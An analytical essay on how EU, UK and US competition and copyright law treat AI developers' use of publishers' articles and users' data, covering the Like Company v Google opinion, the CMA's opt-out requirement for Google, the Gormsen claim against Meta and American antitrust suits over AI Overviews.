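Like Company runs websites funded by advertising. In July 2023 one of them reported that the singer Kozsó dreamed of bringing dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Google's chatbot to summarise the article. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the chatbot described a 25-metre pool and critics' objections, neither of which was in the article. Like Company sued over this and other uses of its articles between June 2023 and May 2024. It relied on press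 publishers' right under Article 15 of the EU copyright directive and did not claim copyright in the articles themselves.

According to Courthouse News, Like Company's side told the judges at the hearing that the case could determine whether publishers keep any real bargaining power. Google answered that a chatbot generates new text and does not retrieve stored articles.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the Court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he thinks that a chatbot which retrieves an article and reuses it in an answer can infringe the publisher's right if it obtained the article unlawfully, for example by getting round a paywall. It can also infringe the right if the answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that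 the reader no longer needs the original. Paraphrasing does not automatically avoid infringement, but anyone may repeat the facts in an article, since the right protects the publisher's investment and gives no monopoly on the news.

The company that runs the chatbot is responsible for such infringements if they are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them. Szpunar also rejected Google's argument that publishers who leave their articles open to everyone implicitly consent to this use. But his test would probably not help Like Company with its own example, because a summary full of invented details reproduces little of the article.

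Szpunar advised the Court not to rule on training because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles. In his view, training is also not an "online use" covered by Article 15. He added that the directive's exception for text and data mining (automated analysis) generally permits training unless the owner has opted out. The opinion is therefore less of a defeat for Google than Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) suggested. He also calls some of his views on these hypothetical questions provisional (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*).

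The Court has not ruled. Digital Policy Alert lists the case as under deliberation, and Szpunar's opinion does not bind the judges. If they follow it, publishers across the EU could sue over answers that closely track their articles. Even if Google's answers passed his test, the company could still be abusing its dominance, because under *AstraZeneca* complying with another law does not excuse a dominant firm.

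### Can publishers afford to refuse?

Szpunar considered his reading fair to both sides partly because he expected publishers to be in a "strong bargaining position". He reasoned that chatbots need press articles to answer questions about the news, and that publishers can block chatbots by technical means and sue over recognisable copying.

The competition scholar Thibault Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that Szpunar never asked what happens to each side if there is no deal. Schrepel points out that Szpunar himself, in rejecting the argument about implied consent, noted that Google's bots collect pages for both search and its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may lose visibility in search. This gives publishers a poor outside option, while Google can replace one publisher's articles with another's.

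Schrepel counts 34 statements about the market in the opinion's 239 points, 18 of them without a source. The only traffic statistic comes from a marketing site and concerns searches that end without a click, and Szpunar notes that Google disputes it. Schrepel accepts that several of the unsourced statements are standard and may be right, but he objects that Szpunar cited none of the five competition authorities that have examined bargaining between publishers and Google since 2020. Whether the claim about bargaining is true matters because Szpunar used it to show that his interpretation was balanced. In his defence, he had to interpret a copyright directive, and he warned that intellectual property law can address only a small part of AI's consequences.

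The outside option can be poor even with the opt-out of June 2026, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a newspaper received 600,000 visits a month from Google before the AI answers appeared. It then loses 120,000 of those visits to the answers and regains 10,000 through the links inside them.

| What the newspaper does | Monthly visits from Google |
|---|---|
| Lets Google use its articles in AI answers | 490,000 |
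| Opts out while other publishers stay in | 480,000 |
| Blocks Google's crawler altogether | 0 |
| Opts out together with every other publisher | Up to 600,000 |

A newspaper that opts out alone does not win back its lost readers, because Google can still write the answer from other sites that report the same facts. On Szpunar's reading, Google may repeat those facts freely. The newspaper therefore does slightly better by letting Google use its articles without payment, so Google has no reason to pay. Refusing hurt the newspaper more before June 2026, because it had to give up either the extracts under its ordinary links or its place in search.

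The publishers as a group would be better off if they all refused, but each has a reason to stay in while the others leave. Associations such as France's APIG can reduce this problem by negotiating for many titles at once. A newspaper with exclusive reporting is also in a stronger position than the example suggests, because Google can't replace it so easily. However, rival sites often repeat exclusive news within hours.

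Schrepel's objection is much stronger against Google than against other AI developers. A publisher that blocks OpenAI's crawler keeps its place in Google's results and loses only whatever readers ChatGPT would have sent. Szpunar's account of bargaining fits OpenAI's case better, and OpenAI's paid licences with the Associated Press and Axel Springer are some evidence for it.

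## The UK order letting publishers refuse AI use

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, has ordered Google to let publishers keep their pages out of its AI without losing their place in ordinary search results. Publishers can already refuse OpenAI without losing readers from search. The order took effect on 3 December 2026. The CMA could issue it without accusing Google of abuse because the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the regulator write binding rules for individual technology companies.

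### Strategic market status

The CMA can write such rules only for a company it has designated as having strategic market status in a particular digital activity, such as search. According to the CMA's press release on the Google decision, the company must have substantial and entrenched market power in that activity and a position of strategic significance. A designation is not a finding of wrongdoing, just as holding a dominant position does not in itself breach Article 102.

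The CMA can then impose "conduct requirements" on the company. Each must be proportionate, be of a type the Act permits, and promote fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. The CMA must consult the public before imposing one. Like Article 5(2) of the EU's Digital Markets Act, these requirements apply without proof of abuse. But EU legislators wrote Article 5(2) for all gatekeepers, while the CMA writes its requirements for one company and can revise them.

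For Google, the process went as follows:

1. In January 2025 the CMA began investigating Google's position in search. On 24 June it published a roadmap of possible measures, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The Tiger Awakes*.
2. On 10 October 2025 it designated Google in general search services.
3. On 28 January 2026 it published a draft publisher requirement for consultation. The same day, in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*, Google announced that it was exploring a way for sites to opt out.
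4. On 3 June 2026 the CMA imposed the final requirement.
5. On 3 December 2026 most of it came into force. Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers opt out page by page.

The requirement lasts until 10 October 2030, when Google's designation ends unless the CMA extends it.

### What Google has to do

The CMA's final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), requires Google to give publishers control over the use of their pages in its generative AI, tell them how it uses those pages, and credit them properly in the answers. A "publisher" is anyone who puts content on the web, so a hobby blog has the same rights as a newspaper. Publishers abroad benefit too, but only where Google uses their pages in AI output for people in the UK.

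The rules apply to pages that Google's search crawler collected. Under the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, sites use Google-Extended, the robots.txt instruction that Google introduced in 2023, to refuse most uses. Google provides a separate control for grounding in search.

| Use of a publisher's pages | How to refuse | Smallest unit Google must offer |
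|---|---|---|
| Training and fine-tuning the models behind AI Overviews and AI Mode | Google-Extended | Not specified |
| Training and fine-tuning the models behind other products, such as the Gemini assistant | Google-Extended | Not specified |
| Grounding in those other products | Google-Extended | Not specified |
| Grounding in AI Overviews and AI Mode | A control in Search Console, Google's free tool for site owners | A directory, and from 3 March 2027 a single page |

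The CMA's draft had not covered fine-tuning of the search models, and publishers objected that Google could fine-tune them on articles it was no longer allowed to use for grounding. Google replied that it also used these models to rank search results, and that without the articles it might be worse at judging which pages were relevant. It later told the CMA that it could comply and did not expect to need an additional control.

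Page-level control lets a newspaper withhold its investigations from AI use while leaving its recipes available. Google objected that it would have to fetch pages constantly to keep up with their settings. The CMA had seen no evidence of this, but gave Google nine months instead of six for page-level control.

Paragraph 9 of the binding text, the CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, bans Google from penalising a site for opting out, for example by ranking it lower in the ordinary results. Google must also let a site that opts out keep the extracts under its links, which it previously had to give up. The CMA accepts that opting out may affect a site's ranking indirectly, in ways Google cannot fully control.

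Google may still negotiate with publishers over whether they opt out. The Press Gazette article *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* (Tobitt, 2026) cites a report that Google threatened to exclude publishers from its pilot AI deals if they opted out of AI Overviews. If those deals pay for the use of articles in AI Overviews, Google would be declining to buy something it could not use. If they cover other products, the threat looks more like a penalty that the requirement forbids.

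The transparency element requires Google to tell each publisher how often its pages appear in the AI features, how many people click through, and what share of appearances lead to a click. Publishers must also be able to identify visitors who came from an AI answer, so they can check whether those visitors stay and read. The attribution element requires Google to take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately, with a link. The CMA dropped a proposal to make Google publish figures on how accurate its answers are, because its competitors would not have to do the same.

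### The opt-out in use

Google planned to test the Search Console control with a small group of UK site owners before offering it worldwide, according to Engadget's *Google will allow websites to exclude themselves from AI search results*. *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Google made it available worldwide on 31 August. The CMA does not require Google to keep offering the control for answers shown outside the UK.

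Until December, publishers could see how often their pages appeared in AI answers, but not how often anyone clicked. Chris Dicker of Candr Media said that "everyone is holding off" on using the opt-out control for this reason. The Economist had not tested it either.

Google added the click figures on 1 December, two days before the deadline, as Southern (2026) reported in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*. Google said that half of the sites appearing daily in its AI search features had a higher click-through rate there than in search overall. If so, the other half did no better there. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, did not find higher rates on most of the sites he checked, though he accepts that they are not a fair sample. Between the two periods he compared, appearances in AI answers rose for every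 site, but click-through rates fell for most.

He also points out that the reports cannot show how much traffic a publisher has already lost to the AI answers, although the publisher can now estimate how many visits it would lose by opting out.

### What publishers asked for and did not get

Many publishers wanted Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI. A site could then block the AI crawler, as it can block OpenAI's, and see in its own server records which crawler had visited. Publishers doubted that a setting inside Google's systems would give them the same assurance.

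The CMA agreed that separate crawlers would work about as well as better controls, but rejected them as too costly. A second crawl would cost each site little, but the cost would add up across the billions of sites in Google's index. Some respondents pointed out that Google already runs several crawlers. The CMA replied that the others are much smaller than Googlebot, the main one. Googlebot accounted for about half of all web crawling in May 2025, compared with 3.3% for Google's image crawler and 4.3% for its other crawlers.

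The CMA's case against requiring separate crawlers relied partly on Google's own cost estimates, which several respondents doubted. Its other argument does not depend on those estimates. Google's search crawler would still have collected a copy of each page, so someone would still have had to trust Google not to use that copy for AI, or monitor whether it did.

Publishers also asked for separate controls for each feature and each use. Some felt they had to appear in AI Overviews, which sit at the top of the results, but might have refused AI Mode. Others wanted to allow grounding without training. Google answered that AI Overviews and AI Mode were becoming a single experience. It also said that publishers would be "free-riding" if they accepted the visits that grounding brings but refused the training that makes the products possible.

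The CMA thought finer controls within search could work, but would burden Google more and might make the choice too complicated for publishers. It saw no evidence that finer controls were necessary outside search. The complexity argument is weak for large publishers, whose staff already manage such settings, and the CMA could have kept a single switch for everyone else. Bundling the features helps Google, because a publisher that needs AI Overviews must also supply content to AI Mode.

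The CMA put off the question of payment. Some respondents wanted it to speed up work on fair terms because they thought publishers could not realistically leave AI Overviews. The CMA replied that the right to refuse would strengthen publishers' bargaining position. It will watch whether Google signs more paid deals, and has said it may work on measures for a "fair exchange of value".

In their response to the consultation, Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen proposed mandatory licensing instead. They argued that EU publishers already had a right to refuse or charge a fee, but that their weak bargaining position had undermined it. In 2019 Google offered French publishers nothing, which supports this argument. British publishers are in a better position than the French were then, because they keep their extracts if they refuse, but a publisher that opts out alone still gives Google little reason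 to pay.

Publishers also failed to close a loophole for open datasets. Google may not pay someone else to crawl a site that has opted out, but it may use open datasets containing that site's pages if the compilers obtained the pages legally. Publishers objected that the legality of such datasets is often disputed. The CMA reasoned that anyone can use them, so they give Google no advantage from search. It did not decide the broader question of whether AI developers should need publishers' consent, which it left to the government's separate work on copyright.

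### What a trained model keeps

Opting out protects a publisher less against training than against grounding. Google told the CMA that it could keep withheld pages out of future fine-tuning but could not feasibly remove pages it had already added to its search models. The CMA accepted this and did not require Google to remove them.

A developer cannot find an article in a trained model and delete it, because each piece of text slightly changes a vast number of weights during training and none of them belongs to a single article. The surest way to remove an article's influence is to train the model again without it, which is slow and expensive for a large model. "Not feasible" here probably means too costly rather than impossible. The CMA took the statement from Google and published no evidence of its own for it.

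An article's influence should therefore disappear when Google replaces the model with one trained from scratch without that article. If Google instead builds the replacement by training the old model further, the new model will retain some of what the old one learned. The CMA did not explain how its rule applies in that case.

This also limits what any later remedy can achieve. The European Commission has been asking publishers whether Google's opt-out is usable. If it found in 2028 that Google's earlier use of their pages was an abuse, an order to stop would affect only future training. To reverse the past use, it would have to make Google retire or retrain its models, which would disrupt everyone who relies on them. Otherwise publishers would have to seek compensation, and a court would have to put a price on the articles.

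An authority that wants publishers to have a real choice about training must therefore act before the training happens, probably through interim measures. Delay also weakens publishers in negotiations, because once Google has trained on a newspaper's archive, the newspaper can withhold only new articles and permission to use its work for grounding.

### How the UK route compares with an abuse case

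The CMA imposed the requirement less than eight months after designating Google and less than seventeen months after starting its investigation. The Bundeskartellamt's case against Facebook lasted more than eight and a half years, and the European Commission has not yet decided the case on Google's AI answers that it opened two months after the UK designation. Turkey's interim order came faster than the CMA's requirement, but it lasts only while the authority investigates.

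The CMA also needed less evidence than an abuse case requires. It did not have to show that Google had imposed unfair terms, or how many readers publishers had lost. Google complained that the CMA had overstated the order's benefits by exaggerating the share of news publishers' traffic that comes from Google. The CMA replied that the benefits it had not counted outweighed any such error, and did not investigate further. An authority that left such a gap in an abuse case might lose in court, as the Commission did over prices in *United Brands*.

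The order does not compensate publishers for the years in which they could not refuse. The CMA made no finding of wrongdoing, so anyone seeking compensation for that period has to prove an abuse or some other breach of the law in court. Under the 2024 Act, if Google breaks the new requirement, publishers can sue for any loss this causes them, and the CMA can fine Google up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

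The requirement also binds only Google. By June 2026 the CMA had opened four investigations into strategic market status, all concerning Google, Apple or Microsoft. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI may use the same pages subject only to the general law, and Google complained that it faced heavier restrictions than its closest AI rivals. The difference is reasonable for search, because only Google could make a site lose its search readers for refusing. But the CMA would have to designate another company, or Google in another activity, before it could write similar rules for people's chats or for videos uploaded to YouTube.

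The Gemini assistant is outside the designated activity, but Google must still respect a site's refusal when training the assistant's models, because its search crawler collected the pages.

But publishers still depend on Google for readers. KGI (2026), a technology-policy institute at Georgetown University, told the CMA that its proposed requirements would do little to help other search engines compete, because they would not open up distribution channels or make critical data available.

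## Private lawsuits in Britain and the United States

The CMA's order restricts Google's future conduct but doesn't compensate anyone for its past conduct. Compensation is left to private lawsuits, and the largest British one over personal data is against Meta. Liza Lovdahl Gormsen, a competition-law scholar, is suing the company in the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court, on behalf of more than 46 million Facebook users. Fountain Court's *The Court of Appeal rejects Meta's attempt to exclude the remedy* (2026) values the claim at about £3 billion. The users paid Facebook no money, so much of the litigation has been about how to measure their losses.

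### Gormsen's claim and its first failure

Gormsen relies on section 18 of the Competition Act 1998, the British counterpart of Article 102. She objects to Facebook making accounts conditional on data from outside the network, the practice that the Bundeskartellamt prohibited in 2019. According to the Court of Appeal's *Meta Platforms Inc & Ors v Gormsen* (2026), she argues that this was an unfair price as well as an unfair term, because Facebook either charged users too much for the network, taking their data as payment, or paid them too little for their data, giving them the network as payment.

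Gormsen's claim against Meta covers everyone who used a Facebook account in the UK between February 2016 and October 2023, except those who opt out. The tribunal must certify such a claim, and for that the claimant's expert must offer a method with a realistic prospect of showing loss across the whole class. Gormsen's side first proposed to calculate how far Meta's profits exceeded a normal return and treat part of the excess as the users' loss.

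On 20 February 2023 the tribunal refused to certify the claim on that basis. Meta earns its profits from advertisers, and users do not necessarily lose an equal amount. But the tribunal put the claim on hold and let Gormsen submit an amended version, as the Court of Appeal's *Meta Platforms Inc & Ors v Gormsen* (2024) recounts.

### Pricing a bargain that never took place

The amended claim concentrated on the data collected outside Facebook and relied on Fiona Scott Morton, an economist at Yale. She proposed working out what Facebook and its users would have agreed to if Facebook had had to negotiate. She would use the Nash bargaining model, which divides the gain from a deal between the parties based on what each side would get without a deal, the total gain from agreeing, and each side's bargaining power. The tribunal certified the claim in February 2024, and that November the Court of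 Appeal refused Meta permission to challenge the decision.

Some invented figures show how the method works. Suppose Facebook earns and spends the following on one user in a year:

| | With data from outside Facebook | With Facebook's own data only |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue | £40 | £30 |
| Cost of the service | £12 | £10 |
| Profit | £28 | £20 |

The outside data are worth £8 a year to Facebook, the difference between the two profits. Suppose the user would put up with the tracking for £2. Any payment between £2 and £8 then leaves both sides better off, and the model settles where in that range it falls. If *G* is Facebook's gain, *c* the least the user would accept, and *α* the user's share of the difference, the payment is:

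*p* = *c* + *α*(*G* − *c*)

With equal shares, the user gets 2 + 0.5 × 6 = £5. If the user's share, *α*, is only a fifth, the payment falls to £3.20. For 46 million people, the total falls from £230 million to about £147 million a year, so the experts have good reason to dispute *α*.

The outside option matters even more. The calculation assumes that a user who refuses tracking keeps Facebook, but in reality they lost access to it. Suppose the user values Facebook at £50 a year, or £48 after allowing for the tracking. Without a deal, the user loses that £48 and Facebook loses its £28 profit. Dividing the total of £76 equally gives each side £38, so the user would owe Facebook £10. Gormsen therefore has to win the argument about the unfair term before the model produces any payment to users.

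She also needs evidence for *G*. After Apple began requiring apps to ask permission to track users in April 2021, far fewer iPhone users allowed tracking, and Facebook estimated the financial impact at about $10 billion. An expert could start from this figure, though it isn't limited to Britain.

Gormsen also cites Facebook's first attempt to track people on other sites, an advertising product called Beacon, which it launched in 2007 and shut down in 2009 after a public backlash. Facebook began using data from other companies' sites to target advertisements only in June 2014, and she argues that competition had held it back until then. The Düsseldorf court had wanted this kind of comparison with a competitive market from the Bundeskartellamt. One objection is that online advertising changed a great deal between 2007 and 2014, regardless of any change in Facebook's market power.

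### If Meta would never have paid

Meta denies that it is dominant and that it abused any dominance. It also says that it would never have paid users, and that no online platform funded by people's attention does so. If the tribunal accepted that Meta would never have paid, ordinary damages might be nothing even if the terms were abusive, because ordinary damages restore people to the financial position they would otherwise have been in.

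In 2025 Gormsen therefore added an alternative claim for "user damages", which English courts award when someone uses another person's property without permission but causes no financial loss. A judge in 1914 gave the example of someone who rides a stable owner's horse without asking and returns it in good health, but still owes the price of the hire. The court works out what a reasonable owner and a reasonable rider would have agreed, whether or not either would have made the deal.

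User damages would help the users who minded the tracking most. In the invented example, someone who would not accept tracking for less than £12 would never have reached a deal with Facebook, which gained only £8. Under the ordinary measure of damages, that person has lost no money, even though they were harmed more than someone who would have accepted £2. User damages treat them as a willing seller and set a price for the use of their data.

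The tribunal allowed the amendment in September 2025, and Meta appealed. The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal on 29 July 2026, mainly because a trial will establish facts that could make the legal question irrelevant, since the tribunal may quantify the abuse itself. If Meta gave users 50 units of value for data worth 90, the abuse is an underpayment of 40 units, and the ordinary damages are probably also 40.

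The judges also thought it "strongly arguable" that earlier cases do not rule out user damages in competition law. Meta had argued that such damages exist only to protect property and that users had consented. The court replied that English judges have already extended them beyond property, for example to the misuse of private information, and that consent obtained through an abusive condition may be void. It did not decide whether users can recover such damages.

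For British users, competition law may offer a better chance of compensation for lost control over data. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court blocked a mass claim on behalf of iPhone users because the data-protection act then in force compensated only for material damage or distress. The court also remarked that user damages would be appropriate in a claim for misuse of private information.

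The trial is due in October 2028 and should last ten weeks. By the time users learn whether Meta owes them anything, more than twelve years will have passed since the start of the claim period.

### One contributor's share of a model

Meta also argued that a hypothetical bargain with all users at once would overstate what individuals would have agreed. The tribunal let the claim proceed because the Competition Act allows it to award one total for a class without assessing each person's loss, as the barristers' chambers One Essex Court explains.

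The objection is not very strong economically against Facebook's users. Facebook earns revenue by showing advertisements to individual users, so it loses roughly the same amount each time another user refuses tracking. Bargaining with one user or with millions should therefore give a similar sum per person.

That approach doesn't work for the text used to train an AI model. The developer earns money from subscribers and business customers, who are mostly not the people who wrote the text, so there is no revenue per contributor to start from. The developer also spent heavily on chips and researchers, so it is hard to tell how much of its revenue comes from the data. And each contributor's text largely overlaps with that of others.

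In a second invented example, which shows the effect of overlap, two newspapers cover the same events. A model trained on either one would earn the developer £10 million, a model trained on both would earn £11 million, and a model trained on neither would earn nothing. If the developer already has one newspaper, the other adds only £1 million. By that measure the two newspapers together deserve £2 million, although without them the developer would earn £11 million less.

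Economists' standard way to divide such a total is the Shapley value, which averages what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could have joined. Each newspaper adds £10 million if it joins first and £1 million if it joins second, so each gets £5.5 million. But the calculation requires knowing what the model would have earned from every possible combination of contributors. Just 50 websites can be combined in more than a quadrillion ways, and a large model is trained on millions of sites. Researchers can approximate the answer with smaller models or statistical shortcuts, but a court would have to trust the approximation.

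A court could instead ask what a licence would have cost, as it would for user damages, and developers have bought enough licences to provide some comparators. But individuals would be owed very little. If a developer would have paid £100 million for ten trillion words, a 500-word forum post would be worth half a penny. Such a claim would be worth bringing only as a class action, and the class would first have to show that the developer was dominant and had imposed something on its members.

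### Why American law leaves exploitation alone

Ojukwu and Tweddell (2026) argue in *Something for nothing*, published on a blog run by the competition law firm Geradin Partners, that English law is better placed to compensate users than the law of the United States or EU member states. This is because it combines a ban on exploitation, a theory of user damages and a procedure that can award damages to millions of people. Their comparison with the United States is hard to dispute, since American law has no ban on exploitation.

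Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 makes it unlawful to "monopolize" a market. The Supreme Court has read this as requiring both monopoly power and conduct that gains or keeps that power by something other than a better product, business skill or luck. Charging monopoly prices is not an offence. The Court said so most plainly in *Verizon v Trinko* (2004), where Justice Antonin Scalia called the practice "an important element of the free-market system". He reasoned that the prospect of high prices attracts business talent and encourages risk-taking.

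In *Trinko*, a telecoms statute required Verizon to open its local telephone network to competitors. A New York law firm that bought its telephone service from one of those competitors complained that Verizon had served its rivals badly. The Court held that breaking the statute did not by itself break antitrust law, and that a monopolist has a duty to deal with rivals only in rare circumstances. The Bundeskartellamt could treat a breach of the GDPR as evidence of abuse, but *Trinko* makes the equivalent argument very difficult in the United States.

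If the ferry operator from the earlier examples ran its boats from New York, it could legally charge four times the cost of the crossing and demand a copy of every passenger's address book. To have a claim under the Sherman Act, a passenger would have to show that the operator had kept out a second ferry and that this caused the high fare or the demand for address books. A plaintiff suing an American platform under the Act over its data terms therefore has to argue that the platform excluded rivals.

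### Privacy promises in *Klein v Meta*

In December 2020 a group of Facebook users sued in federal court in California. Their story ran as follows:

1. In its early years Facebook told people that it protected their privacy.
2. The promises were false, but they persuaded people to choose Facebook over its rivals.
3. The rivals lost users, and Facebook gained a monopoly.
4. With no serious competitor left, Facebook could take more data and give less in return.

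The users relied on Facebook's lies to turn a complaint about bad terms into one about exclusion. Gormsen has to prove that Facebook was dominant, but not that it deceived anyone or how it became dominant, because she argues that the terms themselves are the abuse.

In January 2022 Judge Lucy Koh allowed the users' deception claim to proceed. She accepted that lies about privacy can unlawfully help a company gain a monopoly, and that people who hand over valuable information and attention can suffer an antitrust injury even if the service is free. Both points helped users generally, though she was deciding only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim.

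The case then ran into the same difficulty as Gormsen. The users' economist, Nicholas Economides, estimated that in a competitive market Facebook would have paid each of them $5 a month, and pointed to programmes in which technology companies had paid people for their data. In early 2025 Judge James Donato, who had taken over the case, excluded this evidence as unreliable and refused to certify the users as a class. At that rate, a user suing alone over four years of Facebook use could claim $240. American law triples antitrust damages, but $720 would still not cover the cost of hiring an economist.

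The British tribunal had also rejected Gormsen's first method, but it gave her time to find another. She has a fallback if the judges believe that Meta would never have paid users, whereas the users in *Klein* had to persuade the court that Facebook would have paid them if it had faced competition.

### Publishers against Google

American publishers have sued Google over AI Overviews. Chegg, which sells study help online, sued in February 2025, and Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, *Variety* and *Billboard*, sued that September. Both object to the same tie between search and AI answers that the European Commission is investigating.

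In Europe, the forced choice that Penske Media attributes to Google could be an unfair term, but Penske had to fit its claim into the Sherman Act. PPC Land's *Penske Media says Google's forced choice broke longstanding web bargain* lists three theories from Penske's February 2026 court filing. They include monopoly maintenance, which is keeping a monopoly unlawfully, and tying, which is supplying one product only to those who also take another.

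The third theory, coercive reciprocal dealing, is the closest American law comes to the European claim. Reciprocal dealing means buying from or selling to someone only if they supply something in return. The Supreme Court dealt with the practice in 1965, in a case about Consolidated Foods. This large food wholesaler had bought a maker of dried onion and garlic, and could press its suppliers to buy their seasoning from it. Penske was drawing partly on this history, according to the antitrust professor John Newman, cited in the American journalism magazine CJR. Penske alleges that Google trades places in its search results for articles that feed its AI.

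Google asked the court to dismiss the case in January 2026, describing its conduct as a lawful "refusal to deal" on Penske's preferred terms (Varona, 2026, *Google Moves To Toss Penske Media's AI Overview Suit*). It also denied any coercion, tying or harm to competition, and called the AI answers a lawful improvement to its product (The Fashion Law, 2026, *Google Says AI Overviews Aren't Anticompetitive in Bid to Dismiss PMC Suit*). Since *Trinko*, refusal to deal has been one of the strongest defences a monopolist has.

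On 30 September 2026 Judge Amit Mehta dismissed both lawsuits, writing that the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*). *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (Rao, 2026) reports that one of his reasons was that the publishers had relied on an "expectation" rather than an agreement with Google. Publishers had long let Google crawl their sites and expected readers in return, but they had never signed anything to that effect. Reciprocal dealing is an agreement in which one trade depends on another, so the theory is weak without one.

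The missing contract also complicates the European Commission's case, though less seriously. Under American law the publishers' weak bargaining power worked against them, because a publisher with real bargaining power would have had a written agreement with Google and might have been able to sue on it.

Mehta had ruled in August 2024, in a case brought by the US government, that Google held an unlawful monopoly in search, so he cannot have doubted its power there. Campbell (2026) draws the same distinction in *Judge dismisses lawsuits claiming Google's AI Overviews siphon web traffic*, writing that Google may have a monopoly but neither lawsuit made a compelling case that the company was leveraging it. In his September 2025 remedies decision in the government's case, Mehta also declined to give publishers a right to opt out of Google's AI.

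He had already dismissed a similar lawsuit in March 2026. Helena World Chronicle and Emmerich Newspapers, which own local newspapers in Arkansas and Mississippi, had accused Google of monopolising online news as well as search. Law360's *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit Over AI Tools* (2026) reports that the publishers lacked standing, meaning they were not the right parties to bring the claim, and had not plausibly alleged that Google had monopoly power in online news. American publishers lost three of these cases before the same judge in one year, none of which reached the stage where Google would have had to hand over internal documents.

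### The Federal Trade Commission's wider power

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition". The Supreme Court has accepted that this covers conduct the Sherman Act and other antitrust laws allow. In November 2022 the FTC, then led by Lina Khan, adopted a policy statement on how it would use this power. The statement lists coercive, exploitative and abusive conduct among the things that can be unfair. The FTC would also have to show that the conduct tends to harm competitive conditions, but not always that the company has market power.

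In principle, this test could reach a developer that makes people give up their data. Its "exploitative" half resembles Article 102(a), and its "competitive conditions" half resembles the Federal Court of Justice's theory in the Facebook case, which combined harm to users with an advantage over rivals. The FTC could argue that a company collects conversations on unfair terms and so gains training data that more scrupulous competitors lack.

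Courts may not agree with the FTC. In 1980 a federal appeals court overturned an FTC order against the publisher of the main American flight guide, which had listed small commuter airlines less favourably than large ones. The publisher had a monopoly in flight guides but did not compete with the airlines, and the court held that the FTC could not regulate how a monopolist treats its customers when the treatment does not protect or extend the monopoly. The FTC could argue that an AI developer's case is different because the developer gains from the data it takes, but the FTC would have to prove that gain. Even if it won, it could order the company to stop but could not fine it for a first offence. Private individuals cannot sue under Section 5.

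The FTC has used the power mostly on employment contracts. In 2024 it adopted a rule against clauses that stop workers from joining a competitor, but a Texas court struck the rule down before it took effect. In September 2025, under new leadership, the FTC dropped its appeal and brought an individual case against Gateway Services, a pet cremation company that had imposed such clauses on nearly all its staff. The FTC is not known to have used this power against an AI developer over its data. Its ordinary monopoly case against Meta, over the purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, failed in November 2025, when a judge found that Meta no longer had a monopoly because it competed with TikTok and YouTube. The FTC appealed.

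Section 5 also bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the FTC has used this ban to go further than any competition authority has with AI. Everalbum, a photo-storage company, had used its customers' photos to develop face recognition after misleading them about when it applied the technology to their photos. In 2021 the FTC made it delete the photos of customers who had closed their accounts and the models it had built with customers' photos. The FTC did not need to show a monopoly or any harm to competition. In February 2024 its staff warned AI companies that quietly changing their terms to train on customers' data could also be unfair or deceptive. The warning would not apply to a developer that clearly announces the change and lets customers opt out, even if few do.

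## Testing the doctrine on the main AI developers

European law bans exploitation as such, so an authority there can challenge a developer's data practices without first proving that they shut out rivals, as American plaintiffs must. No authority has yet found that an AI developer abused a dominant position by the way it gathered data. The cases against Facebook, WhatsApp, Google and Apple turned on five questions, and a case against a developer would turn on them too:

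1. Is the firm dominant, and in which market?
2. Did it impose a condition on someone it deals with? Facebook did, because people who refused its terms lost their accounts.
3. Is the condition unfair, and by what yardstick? The Bundeskartellamt used the GDPR, the Indian authority used WhatsApp's terms at other times and in other places, the French authority used the 2019 law on payment for news, and the Commission asked whether Apple needed the condition.
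4. Is the condition linked to the dominance? German judges disagreed about how close the link must be.
5. Can a remedy work, given that developers cannot readily remove data from a trained model?

The answers depend on where the data come from. Google uses pages that its crawler collected for search. Meta uses what people post on Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI and Anthropic started without a search engine or social network of their own, and train on consumers' chats unless the user switches this off. Nearly every developer also scrapes sites with which it has no dealings at all. As of December 2026, the likely answers are:

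| | Google: pages crawled for search | Meta: public posts | OpenAI or Anthropic: chats | Any developer: scraping a site it has no dealings with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant? | Yes, in general search | Probably, in personal social networks | OpenAI arguably, in AI assistants; Anthropic no | Usually not, and it makes little difference |
| Condition imposed? | Yes until June 2026, disputed since | Partly, since Europeans can object | Hardly, since users can refuse and keep the service | Probably not |
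| Unfair? | Probably, since search works without the AI use | Arguably for old posts | Possibly, since developers can manage without the chats | Copyright and data protection law offer better yardsticks |
| Linked to dominance? | Yes, since refusing cost sites their search readers | Partly, since users cannot easily leave | Doubtful, since smaller developers do the same | No, since anyone can scrape |
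| Workable remedy? | Yes for future use, but payment is hard to set | Yes for future training | Yes for future chats | Only a rule for all developers |

### Who dominates the market for AI assistants

Authorities have only begun to define the markets in which AI developers compete. In July 2025 the Italian Competition Authority (2025) opened a case against Meta for building its assistant into WhatsApp without asking users, and described chatbot or AI assistant services as an emerging market. Meta then changed its terms for businesses to exclude rival assistants from WhatsApp. That December the authority ordered interim measures, referring to an "AI Chatbot services market".

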